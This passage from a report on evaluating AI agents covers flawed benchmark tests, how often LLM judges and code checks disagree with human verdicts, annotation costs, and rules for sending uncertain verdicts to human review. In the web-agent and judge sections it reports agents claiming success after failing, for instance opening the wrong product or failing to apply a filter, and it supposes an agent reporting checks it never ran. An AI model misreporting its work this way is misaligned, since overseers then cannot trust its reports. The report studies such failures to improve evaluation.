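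Maintainers' decisions outside experiments also show a gap between agents and people, but maintainers can be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at fixes for slow software. Projects accepted 41% of agents' fixes and 80% of human ones. Of 30 accepted fixes that the study measured, only 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that it worked. Measuring the speed of the software is a better way to judge these fixes than having a maintainer read the code.

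### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its material in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains.

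An automated filter examined the requests, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view from the request, the tests and the original solution before looking at the pipeline's analysis. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true number could be higher.

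OpenAI describes four main faults. Suppose a request asks an agent to make an order form refuse invalid quantities.

| Fault | What could happen with the order form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test demands one exact error message, and the agent words it differently | False fail |
| Underspecified request | The test also expects the form to refuse quantities above 999, which nobody mentioned | False fail |
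| Misleading request | The request says to ignore bad quantities silently, but the test expects an error | False fail |
| Low-coverage test | The test tries only −1, and the agent's form still accepts 2.5 | False pass |

The tests for one task can have several faults. If a test requires an error message to have exact wording and never tries a fraction, it would reject a correct form that words the message differently and accept a form that mishandles fractions. These tests often come from the developers who made the original change, who wrote them to check their own solution and didn't need to allow for other correct ones.

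The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agent review did so in 4.1% (about 30). A likely reason is that an unfair test produces failed attempts that an investigator can examine, whereas the passes from a lenient test look like success. An automated audit may therefore be better at finding false fails than false passes.

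The audit also makes the top score hard to interpret. If the engineers were right, 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least two-fifths of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes. In others, the model must have matched details that the request left out, perhaps by following the project's conventions, by luck, or because it had seen the original solution.

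Stricter tests would catch more bad work but can also fail correct work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens SWE-bench tests by first adding tests for parts of the change that the old tests never ran, then writing plausible but wrong solutions and adding tests that reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 changes that had previously passed. Before this evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 in which the new tests required some quirk of the original solution, and revised or removed those tests.

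In METR's study, maintainers rejected about 42% of passing changes even after the adjustment. The two studies covered different sets of agents, but the comparison suggests that better tests would close only part of the gap, since tests don't measure whether the next developer will understand the code.

### Web agents: rules that are too strict and judges that are too lenient

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared automated scores with expert verdicts on 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, the agent's actions and its stated reasoning. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time about whether the agent had succeeded.

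The benchmarks' own programmatic checks had a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected about 44% of the successful runs. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that gave the answer in a full sentence failed because the rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park". None of the 12 LLM judges had this problem to the same degree, but none reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge passed were failures.

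The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in the study. WebArena uses working copies of shops, forums and other sites.

| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

These rates correspond to 310 runs, of which the experts accepted 119. The judge passed 106 of the 119 but also 45 of the 191 failures. The rules passed only 64 of the 119, along with 17 failures. Compared with the experts' pass rate of 38%, the judge's is too high and the rules' is too low, so their average is close, at 37%. But the average would still rank Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, because both scorers do.

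That reversal rests on very few tasks. Each of the two agents attempted 78, and Qwen2.5-VL led by two tasks under the judge and by three under the rules. The experts put GPT-4o ahead by seven, which could also be chance. The uneven size of the errors is stronger evidence of a problem. The rules lowered Claude's score by 24 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by only four, while the judge raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 19 points and the others' by between five and nine.

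One possible reason is that the judge relies on the agent's own account of what it did, and so overrates agents that describe their failures as successes. In one run, a user wanted the product in the second row and second column, but Qwen2.5-VL opened a product from the first row and stated in its reasoning that it had picked the right one. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge accepted the agent's claim in both runs.

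The automated judges were even worse at identifying unnecessary actions that could have side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged an agent for this in Lù and colleagues' study, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

### Newer judges on phones

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, ran a similar test on phone agents. Two to four graduate students labelled each of 931 trajectories from four agents using 59 apps. The students agreed on 88.4% of pairwise comparisons and discussed the rest until they settled on a label. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose verdicts matched the final labels between 76.4% and 90.9% of the time.

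By the same measure, the GPT-4o judge in the web study was right about 81% of the time on WebArena. Part of the improvement is real, but precision figures can exaggerate it. About 53% of the phone runs succeeded, compared with 38% on WebArena. With the same error rates, that difference alone would have raised the web judge's precision from 70% to 81%.

The share of failures that a judge passes is a fairer comparison. The web judge passed 24% of failures. On the phone runs, a vote among six judging methods, all using GPT-5-mini, passed about 12% when three had to agree. The tasks differ, so this is an imperfect measure of progress, but it suggests that false passes have become roughly half as common.

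The best judge, one of the simplest, received the request, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run, but not the agent's reasoning. Giving it 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model. The final screen often doesn't show whether the agent saved a setting ten steps earlier.

Automated judges no longer err in one predictable direction. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge's underlying model, there were 48 such runs, of which 30 were successes marked as failures. The judge often relied too heavily on the last screenshot or didn't recognise an unfamiliar sign of success. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78, of which 71 were failures marked as successes. That judge tended to accept half-finished work or overlook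 a condition, such as finding the "nearest" car park. A team that changes its judge's underlying model could therefore go from overestimating its agent's success rate to underestimating it, even if the agent stays the same.

### Plans, side steps and impossible requests

Many agents in business software call tools, such as a function that looks up a contract or one that sends a reminder. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on agents' plans for these calls. The judges scored whether the agent had picked the right tools, supplied the right arguments, put the steps in order and covered the whole request. Code scored the same plans against a known correct one, and the researchers measured how closely the two sets of scores matched. Scores unrelated to the plans would match about 50%.

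Judges did worse as the requests became vaguer, especially when they couldn't see the correct plan. Verma and colleagues report that all six judges, whatever their size, scored between 77% and 82% on the vaguest requests, and describe this as a limit that a more capable judge can't overcome. Their full results vary more, from 69% for the weakest agent's plans to 85% for those of Llama 3.3 70B. But for any one agent, the best and worst judges differed by at most about four points.

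The ceiling may reflect the judges' ability less than it seems to, because the instructions told them to give full marks by default. A judge that gave every plan full marks would match the code's scores exactly as well as the agent's plans matched the correct ones, so its result would depend only on how good the agent was. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, the match improved by at most one point for the three strongest agents but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. The judges also agreed with one another 92.6% of the time when they had no correct plan to consult, which the researchers attribute to the instructions rather than to real consensus. Using a panel of judges would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

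Showing judges the correct plan sometimes lowered their agreement with human verdicts. It fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which marked down workable plans that took the steps in a different order. In a further test on the vaguest requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human verdicts 84.6% of the time when it saw no plan, and 78.9% of the time whether it saw the correct plan or one from an unrelated task. A reference answer works well when it lists facts, as it does for *MKA*'s judge, but it can mislead a judge when a task can be done well in several ways.

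The reference scores in this study come from code, which is also imperfect. A person who checked 120 records agreed with 92.7% of the code's scores overall, but with only 82.5% of its scores for arguments, mainly because the code penalised harmless extra arguments. The choice of reference also changed which judge came first. QwQ-32B matched the code best when it could see the correct plan, while GPT-OSS-120B matched the person best.

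Longer tasks raise questions that can't be answered from the final result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 Linux desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each depending on the one before. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling every step with the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

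The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly matched a second person on some of these questions and fell far behind on others. The first three rows use a score that gives "yes" and "no" labels equal weight, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common one.

| Question | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Did this step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Did this step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
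| Was the subgoal possible at all? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Was the subgoal complete by the end? (simple agreement) | 95.6% | 94.1% |

People judged about 15% of cases impossible, for instance because a menu lacked the requested option. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 5% impossible with maximum reasoning and nearly 10% with none. More reasoning apparently biased it toward concluding that there must be a way. This error matters for agents in real use, because such a judge would mark an honest report that a job can't be done as a failure.

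Wang, Zhang and colleagues sensibly had people decide which subgoals were possible and let the judge decide whether the agent completed them. But their headline score is less reliable than 94.1% suggests, because an agent gets credit for a task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. If mistakes were independent across nine subgoals, the judge would make at least one on about 42% of tasks, and a second person would on about 33%. Mistakes probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower both figures, but the study doesn't report how often the judge's verdict on a whole task matched a person's.

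Claude Opus 5 completed all subgoals on 75.7% of these tasks and scored 83.4% on OSWorld, an older benchmark that checks only the final result. These tasks are different and harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the older scoring overstated success. But the step-by-step labels reveal behaviour that a check of the result would miss. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but took 59 consecutive steps unrelated to the request.

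### When errors change the ranking

In these studies, the gap between automated scores and human verdicts depends more on what evidence the scorer examines than on whether the scorer is code or a model. The web rules that compared an answer's wording missed nearly half of the successes. On AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, programmatic checks that inspect the state of the device had 87.2% recall and 98.6% precision. The gap is wider when success depends on something that leaves no trace in the final state, or on a standard that no check covers, such as the readability of code.

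The phone study tested how much a judge's errors change the ranking of agents by comparing success rates based on each judge's verdicts with those based on human verdicts, across 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The most accurate judge's rates had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones. Less accurate judges moved some agents by as many as 13 places in the ranking. Neither of the two judges that shared a maker with one of the agents favoured that agent, so this familiar bias doesn't explain the shifts.

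A judge's precision did not predict how well it ranked agents (correlation 0.00). A judge can have high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, and it may then reject good runs much more often for one agent than for another. The F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, predicted ranking quality very well (0.90). A team that wants to compare agents should therefore look for a judge that rarely passes bad runs or rejects good ones. A team that wants a pass rate for one agent can tolerate more errors if it corrects for them with a small sample of human verdicts.

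A stricter standard can also reorder systems that score similarly under a looser one. Six models have scores on both recent versions of FrontierCode. Their scores were within 7.6 points of one another on version 1.1, but spanned 21.6 points on version 2.0, which requires larger and more thorough changes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra kept the first two places, but SWE-2 fell from third to last. The newer version also has different tasks, so the stricter standard may not be the only cause.

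Scoring errors do more damage when developers use the scores as rewards in training, because the agent learns from them. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained copies of a small phone agent, each with rewards from a different scorer. On the easier tasks, the copy rewarded by AndroidWorld's code peaked at a 54.6% success rate. The copies rewarded by LLM judges peaked at between 39.9% and 45.4%, and the most accurate judge produced the best of them. AndroidWorld's code also measured the success rates, which probably favoured the copy trained on it. Two judges were equally accurate overall, but the one with fewer false passes produced a slightly better agent. On the full set of tasks, that difference disappeared when the researchers compared the agents at the end of training instead of at their peak.

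## What human judgements cost, and which outputs people should review

Finding a scorer's errors takes people's time, and a team has to decide how much of it to buy and which outputs to spend it on. The bill for a set of human verdicts is

outputs × raters per output × hours per verdict × hourly pay

The number of outputs depends on how precise the pass rate has to be. If people would pass a share *p* of all outputs, the random sample needed for a given margin of error at 95% confidence is

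n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when *p* is 50%, so a team with no idea of the pass rate should plan for that. A margin of five percentage points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 385 outputs after rounding up. With three raters per output, 30 minutes per verdict and pay of $60 an hour, the bill is

385 × 3 × 0.5 × $60 = $34,650

for about 578 hours of work. Halving the margin quadruples the bill.

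Checking a good agent costs more than it first appears. If an agent passes about 95% of the time, reviewing 73 outputs is enough to estimate its failure rate to within five points, but that margin is as large as the failure rate itself, so the estimate is nearly useless. Narrowing the margin to one point takes 1,825 outputs and about $164,000.

The time per verdict matters just as much. Checking the 385 outputs would cost about $13,000 if each verdict took 11 minutes, as in the Remote Labor Index, and at least $69,000 if each took an hour or more, as in GDPval. Automated scores can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a sample-size calculation based on how well a judge's ratings predict people's. With a correlation of 0.7 and unlimited free scores, people would need to label about 196 outputs instead of 385. The dollar figures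 exclude the cost of writing the rubric, training the annotators, settling their disagreements and paying the company that recruits them.

### Annotators' pay

Hourly pay varies more than any other annotation cost. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg report on what recruiters were offering people to help train AI systems. Advertised rates reached $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* listed 350 open roles in coding and software evaluation, with a median advertised rate of $60.

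These are offers, not wages received, and AITraining.jobs can earn a commission when people sign up through its links. Offers also vary widely between platforms. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform offering $300 an hour and another offering $24. The category combines several professions, so different work may explain part of the gap. The 385-output check would cost $13,860 at $24 an hour and $231,000 at $400.

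High pay can attract qualified people, but they still need clear instructions and enough time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the problems of US data workers. Each of these would make labels worse. The union campaigns for these workers, so it isn't a neutral source.

An annotator in a hurry can also paste the output into a chatbot and submit its verdict. This is especially harmful when the labels are used to validate an LLM judge. Suppose the judge agrees with people's own verdicts 80% of the time, but a fifth of the labels secretly come from the same model as the judge and always match it. Measured agreement rises to 84%, and a correction based on those labels removes too little of the judge's bias. Asking annotators to point to the cell or screenshot behind each verdict makes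 it harder to submit a chatbot's answer. So does planting a few outputs with faults that current models are known to miss.

### Two studies that counted the hours

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 2,458 checks, each pairing one output with one criterion. Of these, 1,615 were checks of research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and 843 were checks of coding agents' trajectories, which averaged 49,400 tokens.

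In one condensed example, a user asks a coding agent to open a settings file and paste a payment key. The agent refuses and explains that a rule in its hidden instructions forbids it. The response is graded on whether the agent avoids revealing those instructions. An LLM judge passes it because the agent protected the key, but it should fail because the agent disclosed the rule.

The researchers removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. They then tested four professional annotation teams on the reports and five on the trajectories, and hired the most accurate team for each. The researchers went over the trial errors with the hired teams, who then labelled every check. A separate internal group also labelled every check, without seeing the hired teams' labels or any judge's verdicts. The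 two sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of checks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked the evidence for each of the roughly 235 disagreements.

The annotation took about 500 person-hours. Peng and colleagues value the time at $24,500, using a US reference rate of $49 an hour rather than what they paid. That is about $10 per final label. If the 500 hours cover both sets of labels, each label took six minutes on average, partly because annotators could reuse their reading across checks on the same task. The 843 coding checks, for example, come from 210 tasks, or about four per task.

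The study also shows how much the choice of annotators matters. The scores below compare each source with the final labels, giving equal weight to criteria the output met and criteria it didn't.

| Source of verdicts | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal group | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Best of 18 LLM judges | 94.7 | 89.4 |

On coding, the best judge, GPT-5.4, beat the internal group but lost to the hired team by five points. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the final labels started from human ones. Still, whether software appeared better than people at this job depended on whether a team used whichever annotators were available or held a trial first. The hired coding annotators had to understand Python, Linux and tool calls, which presumably helped them follow trajectories of up to 180 turns.

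Peng and colleagues tested the judges in April and May 2026, so newer judges may do better. Some of their advice on saving money should stay useful for longer. Asking a judge to check four or five criteria in one call made little difference on reports, but on coding trajectories it lowered the score of every model tested, often by ten points or more.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) required much longer judgements. Its system, EvalAgent, writes an evaluation plan and scoring code for a given agent. For 20 agents with two requests each, three experts compared EvalAgent's output with that of a coding assistant that had no special guidance on evaluation. For each comparison, an expert studied the agent, read both plans and both programs, and chose the better output on each of five aspects, such as whether the metrics were relevant.

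Experts took an average of 68 minutes to judge each case. For three experts who each judge 40 cases, that is 136 hours, plus two hours of training each, which would cost about $8,500 at $60 an hour. At the same rate, three verdicts of this length on each of 385 outputs would cost $78,540.

The experts preferred EvalAgent's work in 79.5% of comparisons and agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92. The published agreement rates imply that an expert dissented on only about eight of the 200 verdicts on single aspects, but Zhou and colleagues report disagreement about the overall winner in eight of the 40 cases. Either nearly every dissent changed the winner, or they counted every case with a dissent on any aspect as a disagreement about the winner. If nearly every dissent did change the winner, dissent on 4% of the single-aspect verdicts led to disagreement about the winner in 20%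 of cases.

An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of 40 cases, though it matched only 75% of their verdicts on individual aspects. Always picking EvalAgent would have matched the experts' overall choices nearly as often, since EvalAgent won about nine in ten cases by the judge's own count.

### A second rater or another output

A fixed budget can buy more outputs or more verdicts on each output. Let *F* be the cost of obtaining one more output, including running the agent, and *c* the cost of one verdict. Let *v* be the variance between outputs, which reflects real differences in quality, and *r* the variance between raters judging the same output. With *n* outputs and *k* raters each, the squared standard error of the average is

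(v + r ÷ k) ÷ n

and the cost is n(F + kc). Under a fixed budget, *n* shrinks in proportion as F + kc grows, so the best *k* is the one that minimises

(v + r ÷ k)(F + kc) = vF + rc + vck + rF ÷ k

Only the last two terms depend on *k*. One grows with each extra rater and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

k = √(rF ÷ (vc))

Since *k* has to be a whole number, a second rater beats extra outputs only if rF ÷ (vc) is greater than 2.

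For pass-or-fail verdicts by randomly assigned raters, r ÷ v is roughly (1 − κ) ÷ κ, where κ is Cohen's kappa. At *IHBench*'s kappa of 0.40, r ÷ v is 1.5. If a verdict costs $30 and the agent has already done the work, so that *F* is only the $5 cost of retrieving an output, then rF ÷ (vc) is 1.5 × 5 ÷ 30, or 0.25. The best *k* is 0.5, so one rater is enough. If every output instead needs a new test task that takes an expert five hours to write, *F* is about $300, rF ÷ (vc) is 15, and the best *k* is 3.9, or about four raters.

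The table shows what $34,650 buys in each situation if about two-thirds of outputs pass. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| Raters per output | Existing outputs ($5 each) | Standard error | New tasks ($300 each) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1.5 | 105 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 533 | 1.7 | 96 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 364 | 1.9 | 88 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 277 | 2.1 | 82 | 3.9 |

Three raters per output are therefore a poor default for an agent already in use, though two raters still need to judge a small subset to measure agreement. Three raters are sensible for a benchmark whose tasks take a long time to create, but a fourth adds almost nothing. Each FrontierCode task took its author more than 40 hours, and an extra verdict takes little time by comparison.

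Published results favour few raters per item in some cases and many in others, as the formula would suggest. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to check descriptions of what individual neurons in image models respond to. Ratings cost $0.004 each, and one or two raters per image gave the lowest error for most budgets. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied tests of whether one system is better than another. On a set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis tracked how the same people rated different items. On DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, it rose from 40 to 100.

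Those numbers are large partly because people differ widely about what is toxic or unsafe. They also show a weakness in the formula, which assumes that each verdict comes from a rater newly drawn from the pool, even when the same few people judge every output.

The same reasoning applies to repeated calls to an LLM judge. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes a method that gives more calls to the outputs on which the judge's score varies most. The method matched the worst-case error of the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many calls. The calls are cheap in any case. The paper puts a judge's call at a cent or less and a human judgement at $5, which buys only five minutes of an expert's time at $60 an hour. Repeating calls averages out only random variation. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and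 that more votes couldn't correct a mistake the judge made every time.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

Estimating a pass rate requires a random sample of outputs. But when the goal is to accept or reject each output correctly, people should review the ones the judge is most likely to get wrong. Passing these outputs to a stronger judge or a person is called escalation.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a rule, with a statistical guarantee, for deciding which cases to leave for people. A cheap judge model compares two chatbot answers and produces a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the pair goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the strongest judge's score is also too low, the system gives no verdict, which leaves the case for a person.

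The team first chooses α, the share of disagreements with people it will tolerate among the verdicts that stand. The rule then guarantees

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here "people" means the majority of annotators. To find λ for one judge, the team needs a calibration sample with human labels, which had 500 items in the main tests:

1. Start with a very high threshold and count the judge's disagreements with people among the labelled items above it.
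2. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
3. If this upper bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Stop when the bound exceeds α, and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α is 10%, the team wants the guarantee to hold 90% of the time, and 200 labelled items lie above the threshold. The rule then allows at most 14 disagreements, or 7%, because a lucky sample could plausibly show 15 even if the true rate were above 10%. On Chatbot Arena data with a target of 85% agreement, Jung and colleagues' rule met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. When they used GPT-4 alone and simply picked the threshold at which observed disagreement was low enough, they met the target in only 54%.

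The rule leaves fewer cases for people if the confidence scores are good. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's own probabilities were too high by about 22 points on average. The researchers reduced the average gap to under ten points by showing the judge examples of five annotators' choices, having it predict each annotator's verdict, and averaging the results.

Even so, the confident verdicts covered just 63% of the Chatbot Arena pairs at the 85% target, and 56% on summaries at a 90% target. A team with a thousand outputs would still need people to judge about 400 of them.

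With that many cases left over, using a cheaper judge costs more than it saves. At a target of 80%, replacing GPT-4 with a cheaper model in the chain reduced coverage from 77.6% to 68.3%. For 1,000 outputs, at a cent per GPT-4 verdict, this saves less than a dollar on judging but leaves 93 more outputs for people to review, which costs $2,790 at $30 each. Even if judging an agent's long trajectory cost a dollar, the saving would be only about $89.

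The guarantee assumes that the calibration sample is drawn at random from the same population as the outputs to be judged. Jung and colleagues tested the method without this assumption by calibrating on some models' answers and judging other models' answers. The rule still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though at a 90% target it covered only 32% of pairs. This is reassuring for similar chatbots, but less so for agents, given how far the Remote Labor Index's judge overrated newer agents. The method also assumes that disagreements become rarer as confidence rises. If they don't, the search tends to stop early and leaves more work for people.

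For agents, the guarantee's main weakness is that it covers only average agreement. If people would accept 95% of an agent's outputs, a judge that confidently passes everything meets a 90% target without catching any bad outputs. A team that is mainly worried about false passes should apply the rule only to the judge's passes, so that α limits the share of passed outputs that people would reject.

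The cases escalated to people are also harder for them to decide. On Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 90% of annotators chose the majority's answer when the judge was confident, compared with 82% when it wasn't. One reviewer's verdict on an escalated output is therefore less trustworthy than usual, so a second opinion can be worth paying for, even though it would be wasteful when estimating a pass rate.

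Some uncertainty comes from missing information, which a judge may be able to look up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain judge search the web for evidence and try again, and flags the case for human review only if the judge is still uncertain. The method was designed for factual questions, but a judge of an agent's work could similarly open a file or run the program before asking a person.

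### Disagreement and stakes

A simpler trigger for human review is disagreement between two judges. Peng and colleagues' results give some idea of how well this could work on agents' outputs. The sets of errors made by three leading judges overlapped by an average of only 20.6% on coding trajectories and 16.1% on research reports. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

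Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of checks, and both are wrong on 20.6% of the checks that at least one gets wrong. They then disagree on about 13% of all checks and are both wrong on 3.4%. If people settle every disagreement correctly, the error rate falls from 10% to 3.4%. That reduction is worthwhile for reviewing 13% of the checks, but if the judges' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%. Reviewing disagreements can't catch the remaining errors, because both judges give the same wrong verdict. Two judges from different companies are probably better than two runs of one judge, which disagree only where that judge is inconsistent.

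Neither confidence nor disagreement takes account of what a mistake would cost. Let *q* be the chance that an output the judge has passed is bad, *h* the chance that a reviewer would catch the fault, and *L* the loss if nobody does. A review that costs *c* is worthwhile when

q × h × L > c

Suppose an agent pays invoices, a review costs $30 and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong payment loses the full amount. A $50 invoice with a 20% chance of being wrong isn't worth reviewing, because the review would prevent an average loss of only $8. A $20,000 invoice with a 1% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing, because the review would prevent an average loss of $160. A rule based only on the judge's confidence would send the accountant the $50 invoice instead of the $20,000 one.

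Teams have to estimate *q* from labelled outputs, because the judge's stated confidence tends to be too optimistic. When a mistake can't be undone, as with deleted records, many teams will reasonably require a person's approval whatever the estimate. Peng and colleagues' results also suggest treating some checks differently, because judges of coding trajectories were weakest on criteria about using tools properly and following rules, which include safety rules.

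### The confident 800

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs. It is wrong on 30% of the 200 it is least certain about and on 5% of the other 800, which makes 100 wrong verdicts. The team can afford $6,000 of human review, which covers 200 outputs with one reviewer each. The reviewers are right on 85% of the uncertain outputs and 97% of the others.

| Wrong verdicts | Judge alone | People review a random 200 | People review the least certain 200 |
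|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 200 least certain | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Among the other 800 | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 70 |

Reviewing the uncertain outputs removes 30 errors, more than three times as many as reviewing the same number of outputs at random. But most of the remaining errors are among the 800 outputs where the judge was confident, which nobody has reviewed. The team can't know that these outputs contain 40 errors, because the 200 reviews only measure how often the judge errs when it is uncertain.

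The danger grows when the agent changes. Suppose a new version starts reporting checks it never ran, and the judge accepts those reports with high confidence. The judge's error rate on the 800 confident verdicts rises from 5% to 15%, or 120 wrong verdicts. Reviewers who see only the uncertain 200 would notice nothing unusual, because those outputs look the same as before.

A random audit of the 800 can detect this. If people check 100 of them, for another $3,000, they should find about five errors in the first situation and 15 in the second. Five errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and 15 with about 9% to 24%. Auditing a new batch each week narrows these ranges and shows whether the rate is rising. Even if the audit finds no errors, as many as 22 of the 800 verdicts could still be wrong.

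Auditors make mistakes too, so the judge is sometimes right when they disagree with it. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time and the auditors are wrong 3% of the time, 100 audited outputs would produce about eight disagreements, and the judge would be right in three of them. Counting all eight as the judge's errors would overstate its error rate by more than half. Rechecking the evidence in each disagreement, as Peng and colleagues did, takes little time when there are only eight. As with any annotation, the auditors shouldn't see the judge's verdict or confidence.

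If outputs that the judge passes go straight to customers and those it fails go back to the agent to retry, the team should sample more of the passes. The team can also use the audit to estimate the pass rate for the whole batch. Each of the 100 audited outputs represents eight of the 800 that the judge was confident about, so if people accept 64 of them and 90 of the 200 uncertain ones, the estimate is (8 × 64 + 90) ÷ 1,000, or about 60%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro included no such sample of the tasks that its filter hadn't flagged.
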